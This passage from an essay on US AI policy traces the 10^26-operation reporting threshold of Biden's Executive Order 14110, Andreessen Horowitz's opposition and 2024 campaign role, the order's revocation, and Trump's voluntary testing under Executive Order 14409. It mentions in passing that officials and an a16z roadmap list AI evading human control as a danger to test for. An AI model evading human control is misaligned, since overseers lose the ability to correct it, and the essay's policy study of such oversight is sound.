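Yet the letter also objects that the bill gave a new state agency the power to change the thresholds from 2027 without "requirements or guardrails". The same objection could apply to the power Biden's order gave the Commerce Department. The two complaints conflict, since a threshold that nobody may change will go out of date. A legislature could address both by setting a schedule for raising the threshold, or by adding a test that remains useful as chips get cheaper.

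After its governor vetoed SB 1047, California passed a law that keeps the 10^26 threshold but reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn explain in *Beyond FLOPs*. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, combines the 10^26 threshold with a training cost of over $100 million. These revenue and cost conditions address much of a16z's complaint about small companies.

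### Compute as a measure of risk

The most damaging criticism of the threshold came mainly from people outside Andreessen Horowitz. In 2023 Narayanan and colleagues wrote that neither a compute threshold nor "any other predetermined criterion" was likely to anticipate an individual model's risk. Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal while using far fewer than 10^26 operations. They also predicted that if reporting proved burdensome, some developers would keep their models just below the threshold.

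Compute measures only how much arithmetic went into a model, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at Cravath, describe several. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one and gets much of its ability for a fraction of the compute. Mixture-of-experts models send each input through only part of the network. Google DeepMind's Griffin performed about as well as comparable models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. The lawyers conclude that a FLOP threshold will always include some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

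In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported. Some of the models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the totals included reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. Even so, a rule based only on a 10^26 compute threshold would have missed some of the most capable AI in the world.

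a16z feared that the threshold would cover too many small developers, but here it missed too many models from a large one. Anthropic had called 10^26 an acceptable starting point when it endorsed California's law in 2025. Since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 for large developers, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the same report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that regulators should also look at what models can do, and that the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

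a16z's old argument about startups is stronger at 10^25. By the calculation above, a training run of that size costs about $14 million, which many startups can afford. Epoch puts Mistral Large, an early 2024 model from a company in a16z's portfolio, at 1.1 × 10^25. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, made the same argument against a draft bill from Anthropic. He wrote in October 2026 that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). In late November he put the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times the proposed cutoff, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's disclosure a few days later suggests that this comparison overstates how outdated the cutoff is.

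Defenders of compute thresholds can treat compute as a first filter without claiming that it measures danger. The filter identifies the developers whom the government should question and leaves the judgement of risk to tests. Compute suits this purpose because a company can calculate it in advance. Epoch AI calls it "a useful proxy" for capabilities, since models trained with more compute tend to score higher on standard tests. Even critics such as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn accept that the criteria must be clear, and they think a multi-part qualitative test would create enough uncertainty to discourage innovation.

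The alternatives also have problems. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. This metric tracks improvements in method that a count of operations misses, but it doesn't measure what reinforcement learning then adds, and Kaplan sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

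A reporting threshold has to catch most of the models that matter, and by that test 10^26 operations was a reasonable choice in 2023 but a poor one by 2026. The European Union's AI Act shows one way to keep a compute threshold useful for longer. Its threshold is 10^25 operations, but a developer above it can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can add capable models below it.

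### What a16z would have developers disclose

In December 2025 the firm sent Congress proposals of its own. The Daily Upside's *Child Protection, National Security Lead Proposed AI Laws from Andreesen Horowitz* dates them to the week after Trump signed an order pressing the states to stop regulating AI. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* would have Congress, not the states, take the lead on rules for developing models. It also proposes a national standard for transparency, which it compares to the nutrition labels on food. The developer of a base model would have to state

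- who built it;
- when it came out and what period its training data covers;
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it handles;
- the languages it supports;
- its terms of service or licence.

Most developers already publish nearly everything on the list. It is meant to help customers choose a product and would give the government little information about security. It leaves out training compute, the protection of model weights and the results of safety tests, which were the main subjects of section 4.2. Developers also would not have to disclose anything before releasing a model.

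Elsewhere the roadmap suggests that a federal office test AI for its ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and to evade human control. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model also includes these abilities. But the roadmap doesn't propose requiring developers to tell this office what they are training, so officials might not learn of a dangerous model before the public does.

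The roadmap would also exempt "less powerful models" from the disclosures, but it does not specify how to measure a model's power. Congress would have to choose between compute, cost and tested capability, the same choice Biden's officials faced in 2023.

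## The 2024 campaign and the revocation of January 2025

In the summer of 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz raised their complaints about the order in the presidential campaign, though they gave at least as much weight to taxes and cryptocurrency.

### The Little Tech Agenda and the endorsement

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) published *The Little Tech Agenda* on 5 July 2024. It called bad government policy the greatest threat to technology startups, which they call "Little Tech" to distinguish them from large established companies. They promised to support politicians who helped Little Tech and to oppose those who did not, "regardless of party".

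The essay gives six examples of government hostility to startups, and only one concerns AI. It accuses regulators of preparing to use the same investigations, prosecutions and threats against AI that they had used against blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies. The founders do not mention Biden's order, its threshold or open weights. Their other examples include pressure on banks to drop startups as customers, obstacles to selling startups to larger companies, and a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains.

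Horowitz and Andreessen were more specific on 16 July, when they both endorsed Trump in *Trump Vs. Biden* (2024), an episode of their podcast. Hetzner, in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*, reports that their three main arguments concerned taxes, AI and cryptocurrency. Andreessen said the administration was going to create "an OPEC of AI", and wondered whether officials were ignorant or were building a cartel on purpose. OPEC's members keep the price of oil up by agreeing to limit production, so the comparison would fit a licensing system better than a duty to report.

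This part is titled "Discussion on Executive Order limiting math operations in AI" in the podcast's chapter list, which FinTech Weekly reproduced. The order set no such limit. According to the list, the founders discussed cryptocurrency for about 15 minutes before AI.

In a passage transcribed in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), Horowitz compared the administration's approach to outlawing cars because somebody might build one that went 500 miles an hour. He thought officials were worrying about sentient machines that nobody was close to building. But the order outlawed no models, and the dangers it listed in section 3(k) did not depend on sentience.

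Andreessen said that the Biden Treasury's proposed tax on unrealised gains mattered most to him. People with more than $100 million would have paid 25 per cent a year on increases in the value of assets they had not sold. Andreessen argued that founders would have to keep selling shares to pay tax on companies that had not yet made them any money, and that venture capital would collapse. He called the proposal "sort of the final straw for me". Only Congress could have enacted the tax, whereas a new president could revoke the executive order alone.

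Techdirt, a technology blog hostile to both men, argues that their real grievance was a lack of access. Horowitz complained on the podcast that they had tried and failed to meet Biden, and that the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which was pursuing cryptocurrency companies, had ignored at least half a dozen requests. On AI, though, they had reached the officials who mattered most. Horowitz said they had met Biden's chief of staff, his national security adviser and Raimondo, whose department ran both the reporting duty and the review of open weights.

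### The money

On the day of the endorsement, *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump* (Chapman and Allison, 2024) reported that both men planned to give significant sums of their own money, not the firm's, to Trump's campaign. Andreessen had already spoken at a Trump fundraiser in June. Public records show that he gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, according to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. In October Horowitz told his staff that he and his wife would also donate to groups supporting Kamala Harris, a friend who had replaced Biden as the Democratic candidate.

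By mid-July the firm had given $44 million to Fairshake, a super PAC that backs or opposes candidates of either party based on their position on cryptocurrency. This was nearly ten times Andreessen's recorded donations to the pro-Trump groups. It also accounts for most of the at least $24 million that Chapman and Allison attribute to each founder, which placed both among the ten biggest donors of the election cycle.

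Trump's campaign had plenty of money and rich supporters in technology. It entered July with $285 million, and Elon Musk had said he would contribute $45 million a month. Andreessen's donation was large enough to get a candidate's attention, but Trump did not depend on it.

### The claim about classified mathematics

Andreessen also told a story on the podcast that he and Horowitz have repeated many times since. He said they had warned Biden's officials that regulating AI as a technology, rather than its applications, could mean banning some kinds of higher mathematics. In what Andreessen called a "verbatim" account, the officials replied that the government had "classified whole entire areas of physics in the nuclear era" and would do the same to any mathematics it thought was "leading in a bad direction". He said he could not tolerate the possibility of linear algebra becoming a state secret.

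TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) dates the meetings to May 2024, two months before the endorsement. Andreessen gave them more weight over time. In July he called the tax the final straw. When the podcaster Joe Rogan asked in November what a person does after a meeting like that, Andreessen answered, "You endorse Donald Trump." In December he told the journalist Bari Weiss that the meetings had been "absolutely horrifying" and had played a key role in his decision. This is compatible with his July account, since he had also said then that the tax came "on top of everything else".

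The later versions also included the broader charge that officials had said AI would be "a game of two or three big companies working closely with the government", as quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site. Andreessen did not name OpenAI, but it was an obvious candidate for one of the companies. Its chief executive disputed the story, according to All Global News' *Sam Altman Disputes Marc Andreessen's Account of AI Meetings with Biden Administration*. After watching the Rogan interview, a sympathetic writer at the conservative blog Power Line (2024) found the account "not at all clear" and asked which official was supposed to have laid out the plan.

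Horowitz described the exchange about mathematics differently in February 2026. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), he says he made the point himself, telling an official that "at the core, AI is math" and that restricting models would in some way outlaw math. He says the official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and added that the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s.

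Andreessen says officials announced what they would do to any mathematics they disliked, while Horowitz says one official answered a provocative argument by saying what the government was able to do. The two versions agree on enough to suggest that somebody did make the comparison with nuclear physics, but they do not establish that the administration planned to act on it. In March 2026 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, called Andreessen's account "True", but he had not worked for Biden, so his endorsement adds little.

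The order gave nobody the power to classify mathematics, and its reporting duty did not stop anyone from publishing research. The precedent the official supposedly cited required an act of Congress. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel secret regardless of who had discovered it. The Defense Production Act contains no comparable provision. No government could make linear algebra secret now, because it is a standard undergraduate subject.

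The founders could still reasonably have been alarmed, because an official who talks about classifying research as an available option may later ask for the power to do it. But that is a reason to worry about future policy, and Andreessen used the story in his case against an order that contained no such provision.

### How much a16z influenced the repeal

Andreessen and Horowitz had a three-hour dinner with Trump at his golf club in Bedminster, New Jersey, about ten days before they recorded the podcast. They must have recorded it between the attempt on Trump's life on 13 July and its release on 16 July, so the dinner took place between 3 and 6 July. The Republican platform committee approved the party's programme on 8 July.

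On the podcast, Andreessen read out the platform's promise to "repeal the dangerous executive order that hinders AI innovation", and said that he and Horowitz had "confirmed all this" with Trump. Techdirt takes this to mean that Trump rewrote part of the platform after the dinner. The dates are consistent with this, but the founders say only that they discussed the policy with Trump and that he agreed with it, not that they gave it to him.

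The policy was probably also older than the dinner. Trump reportedly promised to cancel the order at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, seven months earlier. By then a16z had published its letter to Biden, and at about the same time it announced that its partners would start donating to politicians. The letter may have reached Trump's advisers, but there is no sign that it prompted his promise.

The platform's wording also does not sound much like a16z's. It mentions none of the founders' objections, which were about startups, open source and the count of operations. It says instead that the order "imposes radical ideas" on AI, and it promises development "rooted in free speech and human flourishing". Trump had reportedly also linked the repeal to free speech in Iowa, by promising to ban the use of AI for censorship.

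Others had been pushing in the same direction. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative group, publicised Representative Obernolte's complaint that Biden had abused the Defense Production Act. Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump*, published the week of the endorsement, described Trump and his allies as already wanting the government to stay out of AI and cryptocurrency. Sacks, who had hosted a fundraiser that brought in $12 million for Trump, was another critic of regulation whom Trump listened to.

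a16z's influence is easier to document after the election. Andreessen told The Free Press that he had spent about half his time since 5 November at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home in Florida, and the Hoover Institution says he was advising Trump there. In December 2024 Trump chose Sriram Krishnan, who had been a partner at a16z, as a senior White House policy adviser on AI. Andreessen himself later joined the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, as CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)* notes.

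These appointments came too late to explain a promise that Trump had made a year earlier. They may have helped keep it a priority, and they certainly meant that the administration heard the firm's views when it decided what would replace the order. Krishnan and Sacks produced the AI Action Plan of July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The following month, Casado and colleagues praised the plan for putting scientific progress and open source at its centre. The evidence shows that a former a16z partner helped write a policy the firm liked, but not that the firm dictated it.

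On this evidence, the founders probably strengthened a commitment Trump had already made. Showing that they had more influence would require, for example, a draft of the platform from before the dinner or testimony from the people who wrote it.

### Executive Orders 14148 and 14179

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The same order cancelled dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda, on subjects such as climate and immigration. This further weakens the case for a16z's influence, because Trump was undoing so much of Biden's work that he would quite likely have included the AI order without any lobbying.

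Revoking Biden's order did not automatically undo what agencies had already done under it, so three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It directed officials to review all of those actions and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy of promoting American dominance in AI. It also gave them 180 days to write what became Krishnan and Sacks's action plan.

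The reporting requirement ended when Trump revoked the order that had created it. According to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), companies no longer had to send the government their safety test results. The proposed BIS rule never took effect. The revocation did not change the Defense Production Act, since only Congress can change a statute, and a later president could restore the instruction to use it on AI developers.

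The revocation probably gave few companies much immediate relief, because the reporting requirement had applied to so few. The main beneficiaries were developers preparing their largest models yet, such as xAI, rather than the startups Andreessen and Horowitz said they were fighting for.

### Executive Order 14409 and the return of federal testing

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering a formal government review of new AI models. Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate* (2026) called this stricter than Biden's approach, which it described as voluntary. Only part of Biden's approach was voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let a government institute test their models, but section 4.2 made reporting compulsory.

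Trump first called off the signing of a new order because he thought the draft too burdensome. The main change in the version he signed on 2 June was that the government could examine a model for up to 30 days before others received it, down from 90. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) begins by praising his administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers. It then asks several agencies to design a system for testing the most capable models before their release.

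| | Order 14110, section 4.2 (2023) | Order 14409, section 3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations, until Commerce set other conditions | Cyber capabilities above a threshold based on classified tests |
| Who decides what is covered | Secretary of Commerce | Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
| What the government gets | Reports on training, security and test results | Access to the model |
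| Main dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Large computing clusters | Owners had to report them | Not covered |

The new order therefore resembles the 2024 testing agreements more than the reporting duty. Under section 3, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before providing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The section expressly does not authorise any compulsory licence or other approval to release a model.

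The government avoids one of the main weaknesses of a compute threshold by testing what models can do. Tests could cover a small model that is very good at breaking into computers and exclude a huge one that is bad at it. But a company cannot know its score on a secret test in advance, so the threshold of 10^26 operations was more predictable for a startup trying to plan.

The government also learns less about upcoming models, because Section 4.2 covered planned training runs, whereas the new framework covers models close to release. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the risks.

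It is also unclear how voluntary the system is in practice. Companies that want government contracts have a strong reason to cooperate. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Biden's order gave no official that power.

Commentators disagreed about how much Order 14409 had changed federal policy. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, saw a sharp break with Trump's earlier policy, while the Congressional Research Service thought the order broadly continued a federal preference for voluntary measures. Comparing the order with the arguments for repealing its predecessor makes the break clearer. Andreessen and Horowitz had warned that officials would work closely with a few large companies and decide in secret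 which technology was dangerous. Under Order 14409, the NSA sets a threshold using classified tests, and the government helps choose who gets early access to the most capable models.

Microsoft and Anthropic welcomed the order, but it is unclear whether a16z took a public position on it. That spring, according to Techdirt, Andreessen was still calling Biden's policy "ruinous" on podcasts. The administration's next step was a gentler, voluntary pact of 308 words, under which leading AI companies are to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor themselves. Trump and the companies' heads held a ceremony for it in late September 2026. The following week, ABC News reported that panellists at an investment event in San Francisco, one of a series a16z had organised, praised the government's support of the industry.
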